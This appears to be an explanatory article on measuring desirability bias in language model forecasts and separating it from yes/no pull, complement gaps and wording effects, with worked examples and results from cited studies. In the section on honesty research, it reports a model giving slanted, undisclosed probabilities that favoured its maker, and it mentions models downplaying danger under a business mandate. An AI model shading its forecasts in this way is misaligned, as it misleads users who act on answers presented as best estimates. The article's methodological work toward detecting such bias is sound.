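# Telling desirability bias apart from yes-bias, negation inconsistency and wording effects in language model forecasts

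## What desirability bias is and what can be mistaken for it

Desirability bias, commonly called wishful thinking, occurs when the desirability of an outcome changes the probability someone gives it, even though the evidence is the same. Suppose a football fan and a neutral observer know the same things about a match, but the fan gives his team a 70% chance of winning and the observer gives it 60%. The extra ten points may well be desirability bias. Psychologists have tested for the bias in people since the early 1950s. Researchers now look for it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask these systems how likely a startup is to succeed or a plan is to work, and then act on the answers.

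A model's forecast can change for reasons unrelated to whether the outcome is good. The model may tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, give an event and its opposite probabilities that don't sum to 1, or respond to a cheerful or gloomy word. Each of these is an artifact, an effect of how the tester asked the question, and can look like a preference to someone who sees only part of the data.

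### Only the desire counts

The definition above follows *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007), a review of experiments on people. This definition requires that a preference cause the change in expectation, which is not true of much that is called wishful thinking. The review was therefore limited to experiments that varied the desirability of an outcome over which respondents had no real control. Only seventeen reports qualified.

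Desirability bias is easily confused with over-optimism, which means rating a welcome outcome as more likely than the facts warrant. Desirability bias, in which a person's wishes raise the estimate, is only one of several possible causes. Someone may also underrate his risk of a disease because nobody told him what makes people vulnerable to it, and a roulette player may expect his number because he thinks it is due. Krizan and Windschitl add a cause that matters a great deal for language models. Habits in using a probability scale can raise the estimate for any event, whether or not it is desired.

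A correlation between wishes and expectations is not enough to show desirability bias. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but what voters knew about a candidate may also have shaped both their preference and their forecast, or the forecast may have come first and drawn them to the likely winner. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues give a similar example from sport in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, where people who strongly prefer a team also tend to know more about it. Likewise, a language model that rates good outcomes as more likely than bad ones is not necessarily showing desirability bias, because the good outcomes on the tester's list may really have been more likely.

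A test for desirability bias also has to rule out the forecaster's control over the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so her higher expectation of winning may be justified.

Desirability bias is a form of motivated reasoning, which covers any case in which a wish to reach a certain conclusion influences judgment, including judgments about one's own character or the quality of an argument. Krizan and Windschitl treat forecasts separately because events can prove a forecast wrong, and people who know this have a reason to hold back. Results about motivated reasoning therefore may not apply to forecasts, in people or in models. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that models rated the same evidence as less dangerous when they worked under a business mandate, but the experimenters had assigned that objective, and the models were rating severity. *Replicating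 Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on models without an assigned persona and found no human-like pattern. Neither result shows whether a model changes its forecast of an event when the event becomes more desirable.

Wanting an outcome can also make a forecast more pessimistic. Krizan and Windschitl describe nine ways a desire might affect a forecast, and five of them can lower it, for instance when people brace themselves for disappointment. A test should therefore count shifts in either direction.

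### Events, complements and readouts

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), a set of test questions meant to detect optimism and pessimism in models, includes a scenario in which a student is preparing for a final exam. She has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel shaky. Passing is a binary event because she either passes or does not. Its complement, "the student does not pass", occurs exactly when the event does not, so the two probabilities must sum to one. "The student fails" is a slightly risky substitute for the complement because a student who falls ill and never sits the exam has not passed, but whether she has failed depends on the rules.

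A tester can ask about either outcome, and the choice is the side asked. To compare the two sides fairly, the tester puts each question in a separate conversation. A model that has just answered 60% for passing can otherwise subtract from 100 and answer 40%, which tests its arithmetic and little else. In separate conversations nothing forces the answers to agree, as Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, point out. When they put claims and their complements to a small open model in this way, the paired probabilities summed to 1.18 on average. The amount by which such a pair misses one is the complement gap:

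complement gap = P(event) + P(complement) − 1

It is positive when the two answers together are too high.

In people, desirability bias also depends on whether a question asks for a yes/no answer or a number from 0 to 100. Krizan and Windschitl describe an early experiment in which children drew from packs where one card in ten was a picture. Almost half of the children expected a picture when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them a point. Across the games of chance that Krizan and Windschitl pooled, the odds that adults predicted an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when the outcome was desirable. When the experimenters asked for a probability or a degree of confidence instead, the ratio was 1.01, or almost no difference. One explanation is that people who are forced to choose may guess, and a wish can influence a guess, while people asked for a percentage can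 work it out from the cards. In more lifelike settings, such as a darts contest between two teams, stated probabilities did shift a little, though the studies disagreed. A shift in a model's yes/no answers is therefore not enough to conclude that its percentages shift too.

The tester of a model must also choose a readout, the method of obtaining a probability from it. The simplest is to have the model write a number. Another common readout uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) as it produces text. The tester takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer and rescales them to sum to one. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) applied both readouts to the same questions and the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. On average, the probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to 0.26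 less than one with first-token probabilities and 0.05 more than one with written probabilities. A claim about "the model's probability" is therefore incomplete without the readout used.

### Three artifacts and one exam

Suppose that a model gives 60% to "the student passes" and, in a separate conversation, 55% to "the student does not pass". The two answers add up to 115%, a complement gap of 15 points. A researcher who asked only the first question could report optimism, and one who asked only the second could report pessimism, because 55% for not passing leaves only 45% for passing. Neither researcher could infer a preference from her one number. At least three things other than a preference could have produced this pair of answers.

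Acquiescence, or yes-bias, is a tendency to endorse whatever proposition the question contains. With numerical answers, it means rating that proposition too probable. If the evidence supports a 52.5% chance of passing, and the model adds 7.5 points to any proposition it is asked about, it will answer 60% for passing and 55% for failing. It would add the same 7.5 points to an outcome nobody has a stake in, such as rain on Tuesday. Acquiescence differs from answer-word pull, which is a preference for the word "yes" or "no" itself, whatever judgment the word expresses. The two can work against each other. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models answering in English leaned toward "no" even in most cases where "no" meant agreement.

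Inconsistency under negation can produce the same pair without any general lean toward agreement. The evidence might support 60% for passing, so that the first answer is right and the second should be 40%. But the model gives too little weight to the "not" and answers 55%. Or the two questions may draw the model's attention to different evidence, the classes she attended in one case and the shaky topics in the other. Krizan and Windschitl discuss a human version of this, in which people attend mainly to evidence about the outcome that the question names. They stress that a question's wording can cause this lopsided attention just as a desire can, but it is a desirability bias only when a desire causes it. The complement gap alone therefore does not identify the cause.

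The third artifact is a response to positive or negative words. Wording valence is whether the words themselves are positive or negative, and it is easy to run together with grammatical polarity, which is whether the sentence states the outcome affirmatively or with a negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) keeps the two apart in its test questions, some of which negate "correct" by adding "not" and others by switching to "incorrect". The exam allows four sentences:

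| Sentence | Grammatical polarity | Valence of the verb | Outcome for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student passes | affirmative | positive | welcome |
| The student does not pass | negated | positive | unwelcome |
| The student fails | affirmative | negative | unwelcome |
| The student does not fail | negated | negative | welcome |

Both questions contain the word "pass". If a positive word raises the number wherever it appears, both answers rise, which again gives 60 and 55. The effect is harder to detect when the tester compares "passes" with "fails". Suppose the evidence supports 50%, the positive word adds ten points and the negative word subtracts ten. The answers are then 60 and 40. They sum to 100 and both favor the hoped-for outcome, but the whole effect may come from word choice.

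A real preference depends only on the last column of the table. Suppose the person asking is a rival who will receive a scholarship if the student does not pass. The four sentences and the student's chances stay the same, but the entries in the last column swap. A probability that changes when those entries swap is evidence of a real preference.

Published work does not always keep to this. Cho and Koshiyama compute the complement gap for pairs like "passes" and "does not pass", and call a positive gap optimism and a negative one pessimism. On the exam scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave 72% and 20%, a gap of −8 points, which counts as pessimism even though a 72% chance of passing is a fairly positive forecast. The invented model's 60% and 55% would count as optimism. In their results, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave both good and bad outcomes probabilities above 50% on average, which they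 describe as joint inflation. Acquiescence would produce the same pattern, and the gap would be the same if the good and bad outcomes were swapped.

### Why honesty research needs the distinction

If a preference distorts a forecast and the model does not disclose it, the user gets a slanted answer presented as a best estimate. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the company was OpenAI, and that it mostly failed to disclose the influence. The paper classes such behaviour as misalignment. Rating every proposition too high is also a fault, but it favours no outcome, and a tester can largely cancel it by asking about both sides and averaging the first answer with 100 minus the second. For the exam, that gives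 52.5%. Averaging cannot correct a preference that has turned 60 and 40 into 70 and 30, because those answers already sum to 100. Addressing it requires changing the model's training, or at least getting the model to disclose the influence.

### The order of work

The tester should first measure the model's bias toward answering yes or no, using questions whose answers nobody could care about, because this bias will be present in every later measurement. The next step is to ask about the same event from both sides, in separate conversations and with the same readout, to see how far the two probabilities are from adding up to one, and in which direction. The tester then separates words from outcomes, using sentences like the four in the table, so that "pass" and "fail" each describe a welcome result as often as an unwelcome one. Only then is it worth reversing the desirability of the outcome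 while keeping the evidence and the question fixed. The final analysis has to estimate the effect of desirability separately from the effects of the side asked about, the polarity of the question and the valence of the words.

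## Measuring a model's pull toward yes or no

Suppose a tester asks a model, "Will the number on the next bus be even? Answer yes or no", and the model answers "yes". The model may have assigned a higher probability to an even number than to an odd one. It may also tend to answer "yes" regardless of the question, or to choose whichever option comes first in the prompt. A single answer isn't enough to tell which of these produced the "yes".

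Nobody cares whether a bus number is even, so if the model leans toward "yes" here, the lean can't be a desirability bias.

### Four changes to one question

The tester first asks the question without "yes" and "no" as options, for example, "Which is more likely? A: the number is even. B: the number is odd." She swaps the two options in half of the conversations in case the model tends to pick a particular letter or position. If the model picks "even" half the time here, but answers "yes" to "Will the number be even?" only 40% of the time, the yes/no format has shifted the answer by ten percentage points, though this comparison doesn't show why.

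Next she reverses the question and asks, "Will the number be odd?" A model with a view about bus numbers should now switch its answer, while a model that leans toward "no" will often answer "no" again. Even and odd suit this purpose because they are complements that need no "not". Then she reverses the printed order, so that the instruction reads "Answer no or yes". Here are some invented results:

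| Question | Printed order | Share answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Will the number be even? | yes or no | 45% |
| Will the number be odd? | yes or no | 45% |
| Will the number be even? | no or yes | 35% |
| Will the number be odd? | no or yes | 35% |

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a simple way to analyse such a table. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses "even" when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ the probability that it chooses "even" when "no" expresses it. The pull is the difference:

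b = p₊ − p₋

If the model's answers depend only on its judgment, the two probabilities are equal and b is zero. In the table, with "yes" printed first, p₊ is 0.45. The model answers "yes" to the odd question 45% of the time and "no", meaning even, the other 55%. So b = 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, a lean toward "no". With "no" printed first, b = 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. This b is the complement gap, calculated from yes/no answers. The average of p₊ and p₋ is 50% in both orders, which estimates the model's judgment with the pull removed.

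A pull toward the first option favours "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, whereas a pull toward a word stays the same. Half the difference between the two values of b is therefore the position pull, and half their sum is the word pull:

position pull = ½ (−0.10 + 0.30) = +0.10

word pull = ½ (−0.10 − 0.30) = −0.20

Word pull ranges from −1 to +1. A value of −0.20 means the model answers "yes" ten percentage points less often than it otherwise would.

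A pull toward "no" is still ambiguous, because the model may favor the word itself or may tend to reject whatever the question proposes. To separate the two, the tester replaces the words with neutral labels, as in "Answer A for yes or B for no", and swaps the letters in half of the conversations. If the model still rejects both "even" and "odd", it tends to reject propositions, which is the reverse of acquiescence. If the lean disappears, the model was favoring the word "no".

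### A reversal that is easy to misread

An early test for acquiescence in language models used only part of this procedure. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested nine models and found that they generally did not reproduce the biases people show in surveys. Braun points out that the acquiescence part put only 176 questions to models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation, and criticises the wording. To turn a choice into a yes/no question, Tjuatja and colleagues added phrases such as "don't you agree" or "wouldn't you say". If someone answers "no" to "Don't you agree that this is fair?", it's often unclear whether they agree.

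Braun's own experiment was much larger. He tested five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on nine legal text classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each item came in five phrasings. For a contract clause, the neutral version asked the model to choose between "Valid" and "Void". The others were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

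In English, the plain yes/no question produced between 31% and 203% more negative judgments than the neutral choice, depending on the model. GPT-4o's negative judgments, for example, rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. "Don't you agree" produced a smaller increase than "Do you agree" in all five models, so Braun was right to be wary of it. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

Braun's counts don't support his conclusion that the models lean toward the word "no" whatever it means. He bases it on the English question "Do you disagree", where "no" expresses agreement, because he finds that "no" became more frequent there too in four of the five models. But "no" to that question means that the clause is valid, and Braun compares the number of these answers with the number of times the model had chosen "void". For the small Llama model, he compares 1,390 with 479, an apparent rise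 of 190%. The same model had chosen the equivalent of "valid" 2,915 times in the neutral version, so that judgment became less than half as frequent.

A fairer comparison combines each model's answers to "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" in the same data. If a model's judgments don't depend on the wording, exactly half of its combined answers must be "yes". In Braun's English counts, the share was 60% to 65% for four of the models and 49% for GPT-4o, so by this measure the four leaned toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. The neutral version is also a doubtful baseline, since Braun always printed the same option first, and a preference for the first option could have inflated its count. The experiment shows that the yes/no format changed the answers a great deal, but it does not establish a general tendency to answer "no".

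### Position, word and verdict in ten models

Huang carried out the whole procedure on twenty moral dilemmas rather than on forecasts. The dilemmas covered subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing some people to save others, and each offered a choice between following a cost-benefit calculation and following a moral rule. Most came from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who had found that models often gave the same answer to a moral question and to its reverse. Huang put the dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. This took 1.35 million single-question conversations. The main results use eighteen of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

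Huang also measured each model's opinion without yes/no questions. He had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and subtracted one course's rating from the other's. Across 24 versions of the rating question, the typical spread in a model's opinion was 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, while the pulls toward yes or no reached 0.9. This difference is a good reason to attribute disagreements between the ratings and the yes/no answers to the yes/no format.

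For the yes/no part, the models answered "Do you approve" and "Do you oppose" questions about the same action, in both printed orders and in twelve matched pairs of wordings. This measures the apparent pull that a simple reversal would find, and separates it into the parts due to position and to the word itself. Other questions replaced "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B", and independently varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order. Huang calls the remaining lean toward affirming "verdict attachment", and a positive value means acquiescence.

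Two models show why the separation matters. Both had reasoning switched off:

| Model | Apparent pull | Position | Word | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | about −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent pull, toward "no". It answered "no" when asked whether it approved of an action and usually "no" again when asked whether it opposed it, so its probabilities of answering "yes" to the two questions summed to only 0.09. Almost all of this pull came from the word "no" and its position at the end of the instruction. When the model answered with letters instead, it had no detectable tendency to affirm or reject. The exact size of the pull is less certain than its direction, because only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no answers were complete and readable.

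Luna had the largest verdict attachment Huang found, with a 95% interval from +0.27 to +0.58, although it looks nearly unbiased in a simple reversal. The attachment also appeared with other labels, including numerals and plus and minus signs. All fifteen estimates, from five sets of labels at three levels of reasoning, lay between +0.16 and +0.42, and none of their intervals included zero.

A simple reversal can miss this because "yes" is always both the word and the affirmative verdict, so the "word" column adds the pull toward the word to the pull toward affirming. If Luna had a pull of +0.42 toward affirming and one of −0.45 toward the word "no", they would sum to −0.03, and the model would pass. Reversing the printed order would not separate the two pulls. The −0.45 is only an inference. It assumes that Luna's pull toward affirming is as strong when it answers in words as when it answers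 in letters, and the letter format may itself have produced some of the effect.

The result also depends on how the tester reverses the question. "Approve" and "oppose" are not perfect complements, because someone can do neither. Huang therefore repeated the experiment on three configurations, rewriting the whole question so that "yes" endorsed the opposite course of action. Luna's verdict attachment with the letters A and B fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and a word pull of −0.29 appeared where there had been almost none. Sonnet 4.5's apparent pull barely changed, from −0.91 to −0.96. Luna's results illustrate well what a simple reversal can miss, but they are weak evidence that the model affirms propositions in general.

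Reasoning before answering helped some models. It brought Sonnet 4.5's apparent pull 0.70 closer to zero. As Luna reasoned more, its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22, but its apparent pull stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level, so a simple reversal would also have missed this improvement. The reasoning setting does not reliably indicate how much a model reasoned, since Sonnet 5, set to low effort, did no reasoning in 99% of its conversations.

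### Why the questions should be close calls

A model can have a strong pull that stays invisible because the questions are too easy. Huang describes this with a formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's opinion according to the rating scales, m is how far the format shifts it, and s is how gradually the answer changes from one choice to the other. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If m and s are both 0.2, the two probabilities for a dilemma on which the model is undecided (θ = 0) are 73% and 27%, a difference of 46 points. For a dilemma on which its opinion is as strong as possible (θ = 1), they are 99.8% and 98.2%, a difference of less than two points, even though the model is equally susceptible to the format in both cases.

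Some models with almost no measured pull may therefore only look robust. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little pull from words or position, which is fairly convincing evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its near-zero average is much weaker evidence. Any model would look free of bias on a question like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?", so the neutral questions in a forecasting test should be ones on which the evidence is finely balanced.

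The bus question has the opposite fault when a model writes its forecast as a percentage, because the model will recognise an even chance and write 50%, whatever its pull toward yes or no. A better question gives mixed evidence about something equally dull, such as whether a committee meeting will last more than an hour or finish within it.

Huang also tried removing the answer code by having the models state their decisions in their own words, which a separate model then classified. About 97.5% of the responses committed to one course, and the decisions agreed well with the rating scales (a median correlation of 0.87). A forecaster can similarly avoid an answer code by writing a percentage, which involves neither the word "yes" nor a printed list of options. But this doesn't rule out acquiescence, so the tester should measure the pull with the same readout she will use for the forecasts.

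### The direction depends on the format and the model

A tester can't assume that a model agrees too readily, as people in surveys tend to. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models answer as survey respondents with assigned profiles, and compared yes/no answers with ratings on a scale. On 210 statements about values, 74.5% of the ratings from 0 to 10 supported the statement, but only 60.7% of the yes/no answers did. When digits replaced the words, support was still lower than in the ratings, at 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did. Most of the lean was therefore toward opposing the statement, regardless of which word or digit stood for opposition.

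Their second experiment, on the tone of 213 news headlines, gave a different result. When asked whether a headline was positive, the models judged 23.2% of them positive. When asked whether it was negative, so that "no" meant positive, they judged 59.3% positive. In Huang's terms, this is a pull of −0.36, toward "no". The average of the two figures is 41%, close to the models' 39.9% on a rating scale. But when the models answered with the letters K and L, in a balanced design, only 24.6% of the judgments were positive. Neutral labels help identify the source of a pull, but they don't guarantee the right answer.

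A lack of knowledge seems to strengthen the lean toward "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, gave four models the same factual questions in two forms, as a yes/no question and as a choice between two written-out answers. For each form, they subtracted accuracy on questions whose correct answer was positive from accuracy on questions whose correct answer was negative. When the model lacked the relevant knowledge, this difference was larger in the yes/no form in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The effect was weaker when the model's knowledge was correct or mistaken, and Mistral-7B showed little of it. Supplying the relevant facts or allowing "I don't know" as an answer usually reduced the lean, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning usually increased it. That last result is hard to reconcile with Huang's, and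 suggests that testers should measure the effect of reasoning on their own models rather than assume it will reduce the lean.

Yes/no forecasts may be especially prone to this kind of pull toward yes or no because a forecaster never knows the answer, though Song and colleagues did not test forecasts.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that most of the 29 models it tested had a fixed preference for one answer, "yes" for some and "no" for others. It scores each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where "yes" is correct and one on questions where "no" is correct. This rule is worth borrowing because an average can hide such a preference. A model that always answers "yes" gets all of the first group right and all of the second group wrong. Under this rule, only nine of the 29 models did better than chance.

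### Do forecasts lean toward yes?

The best-known evidence of a lean toward "yes" in forecasts comes from *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), though it is now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023. Schoenegger and colleagues asked twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for percentage forecasts on 31 questions from a forecasting tournament, on topics such as interest rates, literary prizes and conflict in the Middle East. The 1,007 forecasts had a mean of 57.35% and a median of 60%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. They suggest that acquiescence may be the cause.

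The mean forecast was clearly above 50%, but the paper overstates the strength of the evidence. Its test statistic of 86.2 fits a comparison with zero. A comparison with 50%, using the printed mean and standard deviation, gives about 11, and even that treats the forecasts as independent when they all concern the same 31 events. A mean above 50% is an error only if the forecasts were too high for these questions, and 31 outcomes are too few to settle that. If each event had a 57% chance and the outcomes were independent, the probability of 14 or fewer events happening would still be more than one in ten.

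A model's forecasts could also be too high on average without any acquiescence. People who write forecasting questions may prefer striking events, which seldom happen, and a model that doesn't allow for this will overestimate how often the events occur. Nearly half of the events in this set did happen, so rarity can't be the full explanation, but a smaller overestimate of the same kind could still account for a gap of twelve points.

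Asking the opposite question would help separate the two explanations, since a model that merely misjudges an event's chance as 57% should give a 43% chance that it won't happen. Schoenegger and colleagues asked each question from one side only, so their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

Newer evidence shows that models differ in which answer they favour. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether particular scientific advances would occur by a given date. The questions covered real advances from published work and an altered version of each that had not occurred. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 favoured "yes", DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured "no".

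Rarity complicates these results too, because a model may often answer "no" simply because any specific result rarely turns up, rather than because it is biased toward "no". One question asked whether a method would show that a certain type of opioid drug strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no" because so narrow a finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. The finding did appear, but the reasoning was sensible. The altered version of the question described another narrow finding rather than the complement of the first, so a cautious forecaster could have answered "no" to both without contradicting himself.

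### How a pull toward yes becomes false optimism

A yes-bias can produce a score that looks like a preference for good news. Suppose that a model adds 10 points to the probability of whatever outcome it is asked about, and has no preference between outcomes. The tester has a list of questions in which 80% of the outcomes are welcome, such as a student passing or a startup surviving, and 20% are unwelcome. She counts an overrated welcome outcome as optimism and an overrated unwelcome outcome as pessimism, and then averages over the list:

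0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 points

The model appears to be 6 points too optimistic. If 80% of the outcomes were unwelcome, it would appear 6 points too pessimistic, and with an even split it would score zero. In general, the false score is the pull multiplied by the difference between the share of welcome outcomes and the share of unwelcome ones. A second model with a pull of −10 points would score −6 on the original list. The tester could then report that one model is optimistic and the other pessimistic, when they differ only in their pull toward yes or no.

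She could average the welcome and unwelcome outcomes separately and weight the two groups equally, which would return the false score in this example to zero. But this works only if the pull is equally strong in both groups, and pulls tend to be weaker when the evidence is one-sided. If the welcome outcomes had roughly even odds and the unwelcome ones were rare disasters, the model might add 10 points to the welcome outcomes and only 3 to the unwelcome ones. Equal weighting would then leave ½ × (10 − 3) = 3.5 points of false optimism. Asking about every outcome from both sides is safer, because she can then compare the two answers for each event.

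## Checking that an event and its complement sum to one

A tester can compute the complement gap as soon as a model has answered both questions, without waiting to see whether the student passes her exam. Before interpreting the gap, the tester has to make sure that the two questions really are opposites and that the gap is larger than the model's usual inconsistency.

### Writing the opposite question

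The second question has to cover every way the event can fail to happen. Using this check on language model forecasts goes back to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), which includes a pair of questions worth copying. The first is whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and the second is whether "less than or equal to half" will be. Without "or equal to", neither question would cover an evenly split Senate.

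"The Democrats win" and "the Republicans win" are not quite opposites, because an independent could win. If a model gives an independent a 3% chance, its probabilities for the two statements should sum to 97%, and the shortfall would not be an error. To find such pairs, the tester can list unusual outcomes, such as a tie, a postponement or a cancelled exam, and check that each one makes exactly one of the two statements true. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, generated their pairs automatically and had a second model reject any pair whose detailed criteria were not true opposites.

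"Is the label not X?" can sound like a leading question in English, so Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead. Asking for the probability that the student does not pass also avoids this problem.

### How large a gap is too large

Most models react a little to wording, and many give slightly different answers when the same question comes up again. A gap of a few points therefore means little by itself. The tester can put it in proportion by asking each question a second time, in a new conversation, and by asking it in other words that mean the same. Here are some invented answers:

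| Question | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| The student passes | 60% | 58% |
| The student gets a passing grade | 57% | 58% |
| The student does not pass | 55% | 56% |
| The student does not get a passing grade | 52% | 53% |

The first time round, the gap is 60 + 55 − 100 = +15 points with "pass" and 57 + 52 − 100 = +9 points with "passing grade", an average of 12. Changing the wording moves each answer by only 3 points. This paraphrase effect can be fairly compared with the gap because each combines the errors of two answers. If "does not pass" were no harder for the model than any other rewording, the two would be about the same size. Here the gap is four times the paraphrase effect, so reversing the question has some effect beyond that of rewording it.

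For the repeats, Li and colleagues compute a noise floor, which is the average absolute gap that a perfectly consistent model would show if its answers varied at random as much as the real model's do:

noise floor = average of |(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

s₁ and s₂ are the two answers to the statement, and n₁ and n₂ are the two answers to its negation. The expression between the bars contains the random errors of four answers, but a gap contains those of only two, so we divide by √2 to correct for the difference. This correction is exact if the errors are normally distributed. For "pass", the expression is (60 − 58) + (55 − 56) = 1, so the result is 0.7 points. For "passing grade", the result is 1.4 points. The noise floor is therefore about one point, which is far too small to explain a gap of 12, although a real test would average over many events.

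### Signed and absolute gaps

Positive and negative gaps can cancel when averaged, making an inconsistent model look consistent. Suppose a model has a gap of +15 points for the exam and −15 points for whether a committee meeting lasts more than an hour. Its signed gaps average zero, but its absolute gaps average 15. The absolute average doesn't show the direction of the gaps, however. A second model with a gap of +15 for both events also has an absolute average of 15, but only the second model leans toward accepting whatever the question names.

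The same cancellation occurs in real data. Imel and Qi gave a small Qwen model 48 claims from fact-checking organisations, together with their negations. For claims the fact-checkers had supported, the signed gap averaged 0.35 and the absolute gap 0.36, so nearly all the errors were in the same direction. For refuted claims, the signed gap averaged only 0.02 while the absolute gap averaged 0.29, so a tester who looked only at the signed average would have concluded that the model handled these claims well.

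Random noise inflates the average absolute gap but not the average signed gap. Suppose the model's underlying judgment is consistent, but each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. Positive and negative errors cancel, so the signed gaps average out to zero over enough events. Absolute gaps cannot cancel because they are never negative. If the errors are normally distributed, the average absolute gap is 2σ/√π, or about 5.6 points when σ is 5 points. Adding more events makes the estimate of this average more precise but does not reduce it.

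Imel and Qi illustrate the difference between systematic and random inconsistency with a model that answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random, with equal chances, to both a question and its opposite. Each answer averages 0.5, so the averages sum to exactly one. But single pairs of answers sum to 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 or 1.6, with an average absolute gap of 0.3, so a user who asks each question once may get probabilities that don't sum to one. The tester therefore asks each question many times and computes the gap both from the averaged answers and from single pairs. Any gap that remains after averaging is systematic. In the same experiments, with 80 answers per question, a small Llama model given the relevant evidence had a gap of 0.168 after averaging and 0.184 for single pairs, so random variation explained very little of the gap.

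### What psychologists expected of people

Psychologists studied these sums in people long before language models existed. The best-known account is that of Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

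P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Reversing the question makes s(B) the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged, so the two probabilities must sum to one no matter how biased the support is.

With more than two outcomes, the theory predicts that the probabilities can sum to more than one. Suppose three candidates are running for office, and each has a support of 2. The phrase "someone else wins" brings fewer reasons to mind than the two rivals' names would, so its support is 3 rather than 4. Each candidate then gets 2/5, or 40%, and the three probabilities sum to 120%. But each candidate's 40% and the 60% for "someone else" still sum to 100%. A person who follows the theory can therefore pass the complement check and still be badly inconsistent when the outcomes are divided more finely.

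Later experiments found that even the two-outcome prediction sometimes fails. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, described conditions in which people's probabilities sum to less than one. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums both above and below one for pairs of opposites, and proposed an extension of the theory to explain them. Both papers trace the failures to an asymmetry in how people gather or use evidence. Under the formula, such an asymmetry could raise or lower the sum. If an outcome has a support of 3 when the question names it and 2 when it is the alternative, each of two opposite outcomes gets 3/5, and the sum is 120%. If the two support values are swapped, each gets 2/5, and the sum is 80%.

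The literature uses "subadditive" in opposite senses. In support theory, it describes judgments in which the parts sum to more than the whole, but *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* uses it for an average sum of 0.916, which is less than one. A signed complement gap shows whether the sum is above or below one.

Asking people for a number may make them look more consistent than they are. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, argues that someone who has to divide a 100-point scale between two hypotheses is more likely to think about the one the question didn't name. Numbers that sum to 100 therefore don't prove that the person's feelings of certainty about the two hypotheses are also complementary.

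### One model, two opposite gaps

Li and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B's two readouts with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. The task was classification rather than forecasting. The 160 items came from a set of sentence pairs and a set of medical research questions, and each had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For every label, the models judged whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of opposites.

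| System and readout | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap | Both answers below 50% | Both answers above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.054 | 0.064 | 1 pair | 31 pairs |
| Qwen, first token | −0.264 | 0.293 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Qwen, written number | +0.054 | 0.122 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |

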